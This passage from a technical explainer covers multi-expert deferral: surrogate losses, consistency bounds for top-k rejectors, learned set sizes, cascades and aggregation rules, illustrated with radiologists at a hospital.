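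In one-stage training the class labels are entities too, and the same formula applies. For the scan with class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and a radiologist who is right 90% of the time and charges no fee, the expected costs of the two labels and the radiologist are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1. The ideal logistic shares are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.45, and Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives almost the same shares, 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. The two losses differ more as the number of classes grows. Mozannar and Sontag's loss never raises the score of a wrong label, whereas the top-k surrogate gives every wrong label a positive weight on every example once there are three or more classes.

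### The training procedure

The procedure for training the rejector is ordinary gradient descent on this loss:

1. Collect every entity's answer to every training input.
2. Compute each cost $\mu_j$ from the entity's answer, the true answer and the fee, and add up the costs to get M.
3. Draw a random batch of training inputs and compute the rejector's N scores for each.
4. Turn the scores into shares, and average the surrogate loss over the batch.
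5. Adjust the rejector's parameters by one small gradient step.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the rejector has gone through the data a set number of times.

Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm queries the entities in every batch. The entities do not change during training, so a hospital can instead pay for each reading once and store it. In one-stage training, the labels need no queries because the true answer determines which label is right.

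The first step is the expensive one because the plain procedure needs every expert's answer on every scan, although there are cheaper ways of collecting the answers. If C's reading of a scan is missing, C's cost is unknown, and so is M. The weights of the main model, A and B all contain C's cost, so three of the four weights can't be computed. After training, changing k from 2 to 3 only moves the cut-off one place down the ranking.

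A single training scan has actual costs instead of expected ones. With $\alpha = 1$ and fees of 0, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, three kinds of scan produce these weights:

| Who reads the scan correctly | Main model | A | B | C | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Only A and B | 1.12 | 2.07 | 2.08 | 1.09 | 6.36 |
| None | 3.12 | 3.07 | 3.08 | 3.09 | 12.36 |

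For the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to entity j's score is $s_j$ times the sum of the weights, minus entity j's weight. If the shares all start at 0.25, the scan that only A and B read correctly lowers the scores of the main model and C by about as much as it raises those of A and B. The scan that everyone reads correctly ranks the entities by their fees, but its effect is weak.

The scan that everyone misreads has the largest sum of weights, but its four weights are nearly equal. It therefore gives almost no information about the order and pulls the shares back towards 0.25. Scans like this do not reverse the ideal order, but they are one reason its margins are so small.

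### Losses for top-k classification

The guarantee for this training comes from top-k classification, a simpler problem in which a classifier names k labels and is right if the true label is among them. The true loss is $\mathbf{1}[y \notin H_k(x)]$, where $H_k(x)$ contains the k labels with the highest scores. Choosing the k most probable labels minimizes the expected loss. Training needs a surrogate for this loss too.

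As Cortes and colleagues recount, Lapin and colleagues introduced several surrogates from 2015 onwards that resemble the hinge loss of support vector machines, a loss made of straight-line pieces. Yang and Koyejo (2019), in *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses*, defined top-k calibration, a condition for judging such losses. A loss is top-k calibrated if, for any class probabilities, scores that put the wrong labels among the first k have an expected loss strictly above the minimum. They proved that every non-negative top-k calibrated loss is consistent for top-k classification. Several of the convex hinge-like losses are not consistent.

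*An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022) traces the failure to ambiguity about which k labels rank highest when the expected loss is at its minimum. For example, a standard multi-class hinge loss takes each label's score minus the true label's score, adds 1 if the label is wrong, and uses the largest result. If no label has a probability of one half or more, the expected loss is lowest when all scores are equal, which leaves the labels unranked.

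A hinge loss of this kind would be unusable for deferral. The surrogate's weights, divided by their sum, act as class probabilities, and with four or more entities none of them can exceed one third. The loss would therefore give every entity the same score on every input.

Thilagar, Frongillo and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates for Top-k Classification and Variants*, constructed a consistent piecewise-linear loss and compared it with three inconsistent losses, using linear models on synthetic data. Models trained with the new loss had clearly lower top-k error when the label probabilities fell in a region where only that loss was consistent. Cortes and colleagues object that losses of this type are too hard to compute and optimise to give effective algorithms.

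The logistic loss avoids the problem without any special construction. At its minimum the shares equal the class probabilities, so the full ranking and every top-k set are correct. Earlier work had already shown that it is consistent for top-k classification. Cortes and colleagues added an H-consistency bound, which guarantees that if the excess logistic loss is a small number $\epsilon$, the excess top-k loss is at most about $k\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.

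Their proof splits the excess top-k loss into k differences between two probabilities and bounds each difference separately. The logistic case shows why this works. Suppose the classifier leaves out label a and includes label b, although $p_a > p_b$. Then b's share is at least as large as a's. Under that restriction, the two labels' part of the loss is lowest when their shares are equal, whereas the unrestricted minimum has shares in proportion to $p_a$ and $p_b$. The mistake therefore adds at least

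$$p_a \log \frac{2p_a}{p_a+p_b} + p_b \log \frac{2p_b}{p_a+p_b}$$

to the logistic loss. This amount is at least half the square of $p_a - p_b$, so a logistic excess of $\epsilon$ limits the difference to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. At most k included labels can be wrong, which explains the factor k.

For the mean absolute error, Cortes and colleagues state a linear bound of $kn\epsilon$, where n is the number of labels. The same bound appears in an earlier version of the work, *Top-k Classification and Cardinality-Aware Prediction* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024). Both papers add that this loss is harder to optimise.

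For k = 1 the bound is easy to verify, because the highest of n shares is always at least 1/n. The second-highest share can be arbitrarily close to 0, and the bound fails for k = 2. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and scores of 20, 0 and 1. The expected mean absolute error is then about 0.000000002 above its minimum, so the bound allows an excess top-2 loss of about 0.00000001. But the classifier ranks the third label above the second, so its excess top-2 loss is 0.1. Raising the first score further brings the allowed excess closer to 0, while the actual excess stays at 0.1. The mean absolute error therefore fails Yang and Koyejo's condition for k = 2, while the logistic and exponential losses satisfy it for every k.

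### The consistency theorem for deferral

Applying the classification result to deferral takes little more than rescaling the weights. For a given input, dividing each expected weight $\bar M - \bar\mu_j$ by the sum of the weights, $(N-1)\bar M$, gives values that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. They can therefore serve as the class probabilities of an artificial problem whose labels are the entities. In the example they are 0.221, 0.277, 0.273 and 0.228, which are the ideal shares of the logistic loss.

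The identity for entities not selected implies that the excess top-k deferral loss is $(N-1)\bar M$ times the excess top-k loss of the artificial problem, because the constant term is the same for every rejector and cancels. The surrogate losses differ by the same factor. Montreuil and colleagues apply the classification bound to the artificial problem, multiply by this factor and average over inputs.

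The result contains the constant

$$S = (N-1)\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_X\left[\bar\mu_j(X)\right]$$

Let $\Delta_k$ be the rejector's excess top-k deferral loss and $\epsilon$ its excess surrogate loss. When the family of rejectors is rich enough to reach the best value on every input, the theorem states that

$$\Delta_k \le k\,S\,\Gamma^{-1}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{S}\right)$$

where $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the inverse of a function that depends on the chosen loss:

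$$\Gamma(t) = \tfrac{1+t}{2}\log(1+t) + \tfrac{1-t}{2}\log(1-t) \quad \text{(logistic)}$$

$$\Gamma(t) = 1 - \sqrt{1-t^2} \quad \text{(exponential)}$$

For small $\epsilon$, both losses give a limit of about $k\sqrt{2S\epsilon}$, so they are consistent for every k. Montreuil and colleagues also include the mean absolute error, with $\Gamma(t) = t/N$, but their result for it relies on the faulty classification bound and holds only for k = 1.

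For a more limited family of rejectors, a correction called the minimizability gap is added to the excess on each side of the inequality. It measures how much worse the best single rejector in the family does than a rejector chosen separately for each input. In the two-stage setting, the right-hand side also includes the difference between the main model's expected cost and the lowest expected cost in its model family. Training the rejector cannot reduce this difference, but the term disappears when the comparison is with the fixed main model's own expected cost.

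The theorem makes three assumptions about the family of rejectors. *Symmetry* means that the same functions are available for every entity's score, so renumbering the entities does not change the family. *Completeness* means that a score can come arbitrarily close to any real number. *Regularity* means that the scores rank the entities without ties, and the classification proof also requires every ranking to be possible. Standard neural networks satisfy these conditions, but a network that clips its scores to a fixed range violates completeness.

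If every scan were like the one in the example, S would be 3 × 0.89 = 2.67. With the logistic loss and an excess surrogate loss of 0.01, the theorem would then limit the excess cost to about 0.23k. For k = 1, this limit is higher than the cost of the optimal choice, 0.15. It is also higher than the largest possible excess cost, because the main model, which is last in the ranking, costs only 0.15 more than A. For k = 4, there is only one possible set, so the excess cost must be zero, but the limit is at its highest, 0.92.

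Part of the trouble is that an excess of 0.01 is large on this scale. The rejector with four equal scores, which has learnt nothing about the order, is only 0.014 above the minimum, and a rejector that puts C first can be as close as 0.008. At k = 1, the theorem rules out the main model once the excess is below about 0.004, and it separates A from B only below about 0.00002. The theorem therefore describes the limit, with enough data and a flexible enough rejector, and does not guarantee the ranking from any particular training run.

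In one-stage training S is much larger. When $\alpha = 1$ and labels are free, the expected costs of n labels add up to n − 1. In Montreuil and colleagues' CIFAR-10 pool of ten labels and six experts, with the classes equally common, S is about 178 before fees. An excess surrogate loss of 0.01 gives a limit of about 1.9 times k, although no single label can cost more than 1.

### What is new for k above 1

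The surrogate predates top-k deferral. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) derived it in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* for systems that predict a number and choose one entity per input. Their two-stage loss has the same weights, and its derivation uses the same identity with k = 1, where the constant term is $(N-2)M$. They proved that the loss is consistent for top-1 deferral.

Their proof did not cover larger sets, and consistency at k = 1 does not guarantee consistency for them. The mean absolute error is a counterexample. Montreuil and colleagues generalised the identity to every k and combined it with the classification bound. For k = 1 and the logistic loss, the two guarantees have the same form, except that the older one uses the largest possible costs and the newer one uses average costs. In the example, the constant falls from 12.36 to 2.67, which makes the newer limit less than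 half as large.

Because of this overlap, a rejector trained with the older loss for top-1 deferral is already a top-k rejector, so an operator can query two entities instead of one without retraining it. Top-k training also does not improve the choice of the first entity, because the two methods are identical at k = 1.

The theorem implies little about a finite training run, so experiments are better evidence that the loss can be trained. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* reports the mean squared error of two-stage, top-1 systems on three datasets, averaged over three runs. The figures here are for experts without a base fee.

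| Dataset | Main model alone | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 23.35 | 18.64 | 13.33 | 8.81 |
| Housing | 22.72 | 16.26 | 14.82 | 12.02 |
| Concrete | 120.20 | 114.73 | 44.46 | 36.75 |

The error fell each time the pool gained an expert, so the rejector was good enough to benefit from the extra choice. On Housing the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.58 for one expert, so the smaller differences there are uncertain. The pattern was the same with fees, although they raised the error on Airfoil with three experts from 8.81 to 10.06. All of these systems used only the entity with the highest score, so the results support the first place in the ranking but do not test the second and third places, on which top-k deferral also depends.

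## Deciding how many experts each input needs

With a fixed k, the system consults as many entities for a scan of a plainly healthy chest as for one with a faint shadow that radiologists might read differently. Montreuil and colleagues therefore add a second learned function, the *cardinality function* k(x), which chooses the number of entities for each input. The operator trains it after the rejector and leaves the ranking unchanged. For a new scan, the rejector ranks the entities and the system consults the top k(x). The idea comes from Cortes and colleagues, who used it to choose how many labels a classifier should return.

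### The loss for a set size

The top-k deferral loss is no help here, because it is always lowest at k = 1. The cardinality function has its own loss, which counts the error of the one answer that the system finally gives. For the first v entities in the ranking it is

$$\ell_{card}(v,x,y) = d_v(x,y) + \lambda\,\xi\left(\sum_{i=1}^{v}\beta_{[i]}\right)$$

where $d_v$ is the error of the combined answer, $\beta_{[i]}$ is the fee of the entity in place i, and $\xi$ is any function that never falls as the fees rise. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily fees weigh against errors. The value of $d_v$ depends on the aggregation rule, such as a majority vote.

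Take a scan with two possible readings. The chances of error are 0.12 for A, 0.14 for B, 0.19 for C and 0.30 for the main model, and their mistakes are independent. With the fees used so far, the ranking is again A, B, C, main model. The system takes a majority vote, and the highest-ranked entity decides a tie. With $\xi$ leaving the fees as they are, the expected values are:

| Entities asked | Error of the combined answer | Total fees | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 2 |
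|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.22 |
| A, B | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.165 | 0.30 |
| A, B, C | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.30 |
| A, B, C, main model | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.130 | 0.31 |

The best choice is three entities at $\lambda$ = 0.5 and one at $\lambda$ = 2, with the change at about $\lambda$ = 0.86. Two entities are never the best choice, because A wins every disagreement with B, so adding B costs the hospital money without changing the answer. Four are never the best choice either, because the main model is free but its vote makes the combined answer slightly worse.

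### Training the cardinality function

The function has one score for each possible set size, and the size with the highest score is k(x). Training treats the sizes as classes and minimises

$$L_{card}(x,y) = \sum_{v=1}^{N}\left(1-\tilde\ell_{card}(v,x,y)\right)\Phi_v(x)$$

where $\tilde\ell_{card}$ is the loss divided by its largest possible value, so that it lies between 0 and 1. For the logistic loss, $\Phi_v$ is minus the logarithm of size v's softmax share. A size with a low loss has a large weight, which pushes its score up. The steps are:

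1. Sort the entities for each training input by the rejector's scores.
2. For every v from 1 to N, combine the first v answers and compare the result with the true answer.
3. Add $\lambda$ times the function of the fees, and divide by the largest possible loss.
4. Train the N size scores on the surrogate by gradient descent, as for the rejector.

The experts' stored answers from training the rejector are enough to train k(x), so the hospital pays for no new readings. But if the rejector has memorised who read each training scan correctly, it will put a correct reader first on those scans, and k(x) will learn that one reader is enough. Training k(x) on scans held back from the rejector's training avoids this.

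Cortes and colleagues' paper gives the relevant guarantee for the learned k(x). If the excess surrogate loss is $\epsilon$, the excess of the scaled cardinality loss is at most $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for the logistic and exponential losses, given a rich enough family of functions. Montreuil and colleagues cite their own consistency theorem in support of k(x), but it concerns the ranking at a fixed k. As with the ranking, the margins are small. In the example with $\lambda$ = 0.5, the ideal shares for one to four entities are 0.249, 0.243, 0.255 and 0.253. A function that scores all four sizes equally is within 0.0006 of the minimum surrogate loss, but the bound rules out asking A alone only when the excess surrogate loss is below about 0.00014.

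Cortes and colleagues tested the idea on ordinary image classification. Their selector chose to output 1, 2, 4 or 8 labels for each image. Its loss was $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the set size, plus 1 if the true label was missing. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, it reached 98% accuracy with roughly half as many labels as a method that output the same number for every image. On ImageNet, a larger image collection, it reached 95% with two-thirds as many. Replacing the logarithm with the set size made almost no difference.

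These results carry over to deferral only in part. Adding a label to the set can't remove the true one, so the error in their problem never rises as the set grows. In deferral, adding an opinion can make the combined answer worse, as happens with the main model's vote above, so k(x) has to fit a less regular pattern. Montreuil and colleagues still report that k(x) gives better accuracy than a fixed k for the same budget.

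Cortes and colleagues also let the operator exclude some sizes. For majority votes, allowing only 1, 3 or 5 entities would avoid most ties and leave fewer sizes for the function to distinguish.

### What a trained k(x) leaves fixed

The rejector works for every k, but a cardinality function is right only for the aggregation rule, fees and $\lambda$ it was trained with. If the hospital replaces majority voting with a weighted vote, the errors $d_v$ change and the hospital has to retrain k(x). Montreuil and colleagues trained separate functions for three ways of scoring the selected set and searched over 17 values of $\lambda$. Covering every combination takes 51 training runs for one ranking. A function that estimated the expected error at each set size would be more flexible, because the operator could set $\lambda$ and the fees after training.

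Large values of $\lambda$ cause a further problem, because the ranking already weighs fees against mistakes. With $\alpha = 1$, the rejector counts a fee of 0.05 as 0.05 of a mistake. At $\lambda = 6.5$, the highest value in Montreuil and colleagues' search, the cardinality loss counts the same fee as 0.325. Asking A alone then has an expected loss of 0.445, compared with 0.30 for the free main model alone. But the main model is fourth in the ranking, so no choice of k(x) can include it without also paying all three radiologists. To give fees the same weight throughout, the operator would have to train the ranking with $\alpha = 1/\lambda$, which means a new rejector for every $\lambda$.

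More generally, k(x) can only set how many experts to take from the top of the ranking. Suppose A and B trained together and always give the same reading. A majority vote of A, B and C then always gives A's answer, so C's reading is wasted. A vote of A, C and the main model might correct some of A's mistakes, but no value of k selects those three. The framework of Cortes and colleagues covers any indexed collection of sets, so a selector could in principle choose among {A}, {A, C, main model} and a few other candidates, but the operator would have to list them in advance.

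### Asking in sequence

k(x) is chosen before any expert answers, whereas a cascade decides after each answer whether to continue. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyses the usual form of cascade, which stops at the first classifier whose top class has a probability above a set threshold. If no classifier meets the threshold, the cascade uses the last one's answer.

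For two models, Jitkrittum and colleagues arrive at the same rule as for deferring to a single expert: the cascade should call the second model when its chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty for calling it. A confidence threshold uses only the first model's chance of being right. This is enough when the second model is equally reliable on all inputs, because lower confidence in the first model then always means a larger gain from calling the second.

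A threshold on the main model's confidence fails when the second reader is a specialist. Suppose the main model is right on 60% of one group of scans and 70% of another, while a radiologist with a fee of 0.05 is right on 55% and 98%. Only the second group should go to the radiologist. But any threshold that sends the second group also sends the first, where the model is less confident and the radiologist is even less accurate than the model. Jitkrittum and colleagues found the same weakness when labels are noisy, in which case the larger model may do no better than the smaller one, and when the data change after training. They address it by training a small extra model to predict whether the second classifier is right where the first is wrong.

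The cardinality function has this information from the start, since its training includes every expert's answers. It should therefore learn to stop before a reader who is weak on a given kind of scan. But it cannot react to the answers on the current scan. In the example, a hospital that wants the majority vote of A, B and C can ask A and B first. They agree on about 77% of such scans, and in those cases C cannot change the result. Calling C only after a disagreement gives the same final answers as asking all three and lowers the average fee from 0.120 to 0.097. Three-reader voting is then better than asking A alone for $\lambda$ up to about 1.28, instead of 0.86.

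### Are cascades a special case of top-k selection?

Montreuil and colleagues' proof that top-k selection can reproduce any cascade rests on a choice of scores. For a cascade that always stops after k entities, entity j has the score

$$\pi_k(x,j) = \begin{cases} 2 - \dfrac{\text{rank}(j)}{k+1} & \text{if } j \text{ is among the first } k \\[2ex] -\dfrac{\text{rank}(j)}{N+1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

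where rank(j) is the entity's place within its own group, following the cascade's order. The first k scores are all above 1 and the rest are below 0, so the top-k set is exactly the set that the cascade runs. For a cascade that can stop early, the proof sets k(x) equal to the stage at which it stops and puts this value into the same formula.

The scores in this construction depend on where the cascade stops, but they don't need to. Constant scores of −1, −2, −3 and so on, assigned in the cascade's order, give the right set for every k. The only difficulty is finding k(x), which the proof takes from the cascade. The cascade finds its stopping stage by running the models, but a cardinality function has to determine it from the input alone.

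For fixed models this is possible in principle. A deterministic model has the same confidence every time it processes the same scan, so the scan determines the stage at which the cascade stops. Montreuil and colleagues define confidence this way, as a function of the input and the entity, and their result is correct under that definition. But to match the cascade exactly, k(x) would have to reproduce the models' confidence without running them, which could take a network as large as the models themselves. The proof shows that a suitable function exists, but it does not show that the training procedure, which minimises a different loss, finds it.

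The result fails for entities whose answers vary on the same input, such as people and language models that sample their answers. Suppose a group of scans look alike to the system, A is sure of the reading on 70% of them, and a cascade calls B for the remaining 30%. A cardinality function has to give all these scans the same number, so it consults B on all of them or none. The same problem arises if A sees the patient's history and the system sees only the image.

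The inclusion therefore holds for deterministic entities and an unrestricted k(x), but it does not imply that k(x) performs better than a cascade in practice. Montreuil and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because they compare k(x) only with single-expert deferral, random selection and an oracle.

### Looking ahead and stopping early

A sequential system also needs a good rule for when to continue. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, adding B to A raises the expected loss from 0.145 to 0.165, so a rule that looks only one step ahead would stop at A, even though adding both B and C lowers the loss to 0.120. The cascade in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) avoids this mistake. At each step, it estimates the quality and cost of stopping and of every possible continuation, whether that runs one more model or several. It continues if any continuation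 is better than stopping, and it updates the estimates after each answer.

They also propose *cascade routing*, which can choose any unused model next instead of following a fixed order. To keep the number of sets manageable, the method discards every set that contains a smaller set in which some model is not worth its price. This shortcut relies on their assumption that a group of models is as good as its best answer, so it does not suit majority votes. In the example, B is not worth its price in {A, B}, so the shortcut would discard {A, B, C}, the best set.

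Their experiments show when it is worth seeing a model's answer before deciding what to do next. On SWE-Bench, a collection of real software bugs, they ran the benchmark's own tests on each proposed fix, which showed exactly whether it was good. The other task mixed mathematics and coding questions for models that specialise in one or the other. The type of question predicted which model would do well, but checks on the finished answers were poor. In the table, routing means choosing one model in advance, and the figures are areas under the curve of quality against cost, in per cent.

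| Strategy | SWE-Bench, ten models | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 40.47 | 58.20 |
| Cascade with a fixed threshold | 38.52 | 47.03 |
| Cascade that looks ahead | 53.20 | 48.69 |
| Cascade routing | 54.19 | 58.21 |

The SWE-Bench gain is a rough upper limit, since few operators have a perfect test for each answer. On multiple-choice and reasoning questions without a reliable check, cascade routing gained at most 1.2% over the other strategies. A hospital is closer to this second situation because it rarely learns immediately whether a reading was correct, although agreement between readers gives it some evidence.

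Several 2026 papers stop querying language models once enough answers agree. *EMS* (2026) queries models one at a time and stops once the remaining votes cannot change the majority. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) compares this kind of strict rule with statistical rules that stop once the result is unlikely to change. In all 192 runs, the strict rule gave the same answer as a full vote of 16 calls. With a four-billion-parameter model, a Bayesian rule used fewer calls than the strict rule but changed 22 answers and lowered accuracy by 0.75 percentage points.

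How well a statistical stopping rule works also depends on what it assumes about the answers. In simulations, *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) found that an older rule that uses no prior information asked for more answers than necessary when the required confidence was high. When the required confidence was lower, the rule stopped too early and missed its accuracy target.

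A policy that can stop early may still need a large pool of models. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) constructs cases in which every exactly optimal policy is very likely to query all the available models, even though their prices and response times are equal. No fixed limit on the number of models therefore works for every problem, although two are "almost" all you need, according to the paper's subtitle.

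*Multi-LLM Query Optimization* (2026) fixes the number of queries to each model before any output is available. Unlike a top-k set, its plan can include the same model several times. The paper cites earlier statistical work in which plans fixed in advance were asymptotically optimal for a given number of samples, so the loss from not adapting can be small when the budget is large.

The other advantage is speed. In *From Discovery to Decision*, making all 16 calls at once took less time than any of the sequential methods, even though those methods made fewer calls. If each radiologist takes a day to return a reading, a hospital that sets k(x) = 3 has all three readings after one day. If it instead asks A and B together and calls C only when they disagree, about 23% of the scans in the example take two days, and the hospital saves C's fee on the rest.

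## Combining the answers of the chosen experts

A system that consults several entities needs an *aggregation rule* to combine their answers into one. The rejector's training does not depend on this rule, so an operator can change the rule later without retraining the rejector.

### Votes and averages

Let $a_j(x)$ be the answer of entity j. Montreuil and colleagues use two rules for classification and two for predicting numbers. A *majority vote* gives each member of the selection set one vote:

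$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_{j \in \Pi_k(x)} \mathbf{1}[a_j(x) = y]$$

The answer with the most votes wins, even if it has fewer than half of them. A *weighted vote* adds up softmax weights instead of counting votes:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_{j:\,a_j(x)=y} w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{r(x,j)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,i)}}$$

The first sum covers the members of the selection set that answered y.

For numbers, the *plain average* and the *weighted average* are

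$$\hat z = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \Pi_k(x)} a_j(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat z = \sum_{j \in \Pi_k(x)} w_j\,a_j(x)$$

The formula for the weights does not specify whether the sum over i covers the whole pool or only the selection set. It should cover the selection set, so that the weights add up to 1. Otherwise, a weighted average can be wrong even when the experts agree. For example, if two selected appraisers have weights of 0.277 and 0.273 over a larger pool and both value a house at $200,000, their weighted average is only $110,000. The choice does not affect a vote, because it scales every weight equally.

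Montreuil and colleagues also score a selection set by whether it contains the correct answer, or by the error of its best prediction. A working system cannot use either score as an aggregation rule, because picking the right member of the set would require knowing the correct answer.

### Ties and two voters

Two voters either agree or tie. Montreuil and colleagues' rule breaks ties in favor of the entity with the smallest index, which in two-stage training is the main model (entity 1). If the selection set is the main model and radiologist A, a majority vote therefore always returns the main model's answer, and the hospital pays A for a reading that cannot change it. If the highest-ranked entity decides ties instead, the vote always returns that entity's answer. A weighted vote does the same, since the entity with the larger weight wins every disagreement.

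By contrast, a second opinion can help when predictions are averaged. If two predictions have independent errors with zero mean and equal variance, the expected squared error of their plain average is half that of either one.

Ties also matter in larger committees. In the earlier example with two possible readings and independent mistakes, A, B, C and the main model err on 12%, 14%, 19% and 30% of scans. If all four vote, the error depends heavily on who decides a two-against-two split:

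| How the system breaks ties | Error of the four-way vote |
|---|---|
| Smallest index, with the main model as number 1 | 0.118 |
| Highest rank | 0.069 |
| Larger total of ideal softmax weights | 0.060 |

Expert A alone has an error of 0.12, so breaking ties by index loses nearly all the benefit of the other three votes. The weighted vote does as well as a majority of A, B and C, so the main model's vote no longer raises the error.

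In one-stage training, the class labels also vote, each always for itself. If a set contains two labels and one expert, the expert breaks the tie by choosing one of those labels. If the set contains every entity, each label gets one vote from itself, so the experts' votes decide the answer. The network's own scores for the classes then matter only when the experts are tied and the weights break the tie.

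### Why softmax weights change so little

A weighted vote seems to give better experts more influence, but the ideal scores of the logistic loss hardly allow it. Each entity's ideal share is proportional to $\bar M - \bar\mu_j$, the expected cost of all the other entities. Suppose b members of the set give one answer and a smaller group of c members gives another. Apart from a common factor, the larger group's weight exceeds the smaller group's by

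$$(b-c)\,\bar M - \sum_{j \in \text{larger}} \bar\mu_j + \sum_{j \in \text{smaller}} \bar\mu_j$$

Here $b-c$ is at least 1, and the costs of the larger group add up to at most $\bar M$, so the difference is never negative. The smaller group can tie only if every entity outside the larger group has an expected cost of zero. Otherwise the larger group wins, so the weighted vote is a majority vote with a better way of breaking ties.

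A weighted vote can be less accurate than its best expert alone. Suppose one expert is right 95% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, no fees and two equally likely answers. The ideal shares of the vote are 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27, so the two weaker experts outvote the strong one when they agree. The committee is then right 88.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong expert.

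Under these conditions, the best weights are each expert's log-odds of being right, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which are 2.94 for the strong expert and 0.85 for each of the others, so the strong expert wins every disagreement. Training with generalised cross-entropy at q = 0.5 would have the same effect, because it makes the ideal shares proportional to the squares of the logistic ones.

Softmax weights also depend on the experts' fees. If two radiologists are equally accurate, the cheaper one gets the larger weight, even though the hospital has already paid both by the time they vote. Trained scores can differ from the ideal ones, so the two kinds of vote need not agree in practice. But in Montreuil and colleagues' one-stage test on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy with k(x) was 95.53% for both kinds of vote.

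### Shared mistakes

The top-k deferral loss adds up individual costs, so it takes no account of whether experts make the same mistakes. For numerical predictions, there is an exact formula for what it misses. Let $\hat z$ be the plain average and z the true value. Then

$$(\hat z - z)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} (a_j - z)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} (a_j - \hat z)^2$$

With squared error, $\alpha = 1$ and no fees, the first term on the right is the top-k loss divided by k. The second term, which the loss omits, measures how much the experts disagree. Suppose a house is worth $200,000. One pair of appraisers values it at $180,000 and $230,000, and another pair agrees on $215,000. The loss is lower for the second pair because their individual errors are smaller. But the first pair's average is off by $5,000, while the second pair's is off by $15,000.

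Votes have the same problem. Suppose a hospital has five radiologists who charge the same fee, and there are two possible readings. Three linked readers are each right on 80% of scans and always err together. Two independent readers are each right on 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated to anyone else's. The possible committees of three are:

| Committee | Sum of error rates | Accuracy of the majority vote |
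|---|---|---|
| Three linked readers | 0.60 | 80% |
| Two linked, one independent | 0.65 | 80% |
| One linked, two independent | 0.70 | 86.25% |

The additive loss ranks the three linked readers highest, even though the hospital pays three fees for one opinion when it consults them all. The vote is 80% accurate at every k, because these readers are chosen first and still have three of the five votes at k = 5.

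The example doesn't depend on perfect agreement. Suppose the linked readers are either all correct or all wrong on a fraction s of the scans and err independently on the rest, with each still 80% accurate. Their majority is correct with probability 0.896 − 0.096s, which is below 86.25% once s exceeds about 0.35.

The consistency theorem still holds in this example. With enough data and a flexible enough rejector, training finds the set with the lowest sum of costs, the three linked readers. Consistency for the additive loss therefore does not guarantee that the committee's decision is optimal.

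Dependence between the experts' errors matters only when the rejector cannot predict it from the input. If three radiologists all misread one visible type of shadow, the rejector can learn to rank them low on scans that show it. But if they share a habit that causes mistakes on scans that look like any others, the rejector cannot predict which scans they will misread.

Montreuil and colleagues' definitions cover a special case in which each expert's answer is a fixed function of the input. For any input, the winning answer in a vote is one that some committee member would have given alone. An ideal rejector could get the same answer by asking only that member, without spending any of the budget on the others. In classification, therefore, no committee can beat ideal top-1 deferral under these definitions. Voting is useful when the rejector is imperfect or when the experts know something that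 the system does not. This argument does not apply to averages, because an average can be closer to the truth than every prediction in it.

### The case for adding up costs

The best committees of different sizes need not be nested, although the main defence of the additive loss is that its best sets are, so one ranking works for every k. Suppose Q, R and S are each right on 75% of scans and no two of them ever err on the same scan, so their majority vote is always right. P is right on 76%, and its mistakes are spread equally over the scans that Q, R and S misread. P is the best single reader, but any committee of three that includes P is wrong on 16% of scans, so no single ranking gives the best choice for both k = 1 and k = 3.

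Without a ranking, the system has to compare whole committees for each input, and their number rises quickly:

| Entities in the pool | Committees of 3 | Committees of 5 | Committees of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 6 | 63 |
| 10 | 120 | 252 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,140 | 15,504 | 1,048,575 |
| 50 | 19,600 | 2,118,760 | about 1,100 trillion |

For a pool of six, comparing all 63 possible sets is feasible, and the answers already stored for training the rejector show which experts err on the same inputs. For larger pools, a greedy search that adds one entity at a time needs only 90 comparisons to choose five out of twenty.

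In the example of the five radiologists, the greedy method of Turkmen and colleagues would start with a linked reader. The other two linked readers would add nothing, so it would choose the independent ones next and find the best committee. But greedy search can also miss good committees. In the other example, if it starts with P, it can never arrive at Q, R and S.

Sorting experts by individual cost is sometimes enough to find the best group. If there are two possible answers, all experts charge the same fee, and they make mistakes independently of one another on similar inputs, then the k most accurate experts form the best majority for any odd k. The additive loss is therefore a reasonable choice for experts with separate training and sources of information, but a poor one for several models trained on the same data.

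### Training on the committee's answer

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, applied the training loss to the combined answer. Their system trains a classifier together with a *deferrer*, which gives each expert and the classifier a weight $D_j(x)$ between 0 and 1. With several classes, the committee's probability for label y is

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{W_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{W_{y'}(x)}}$$

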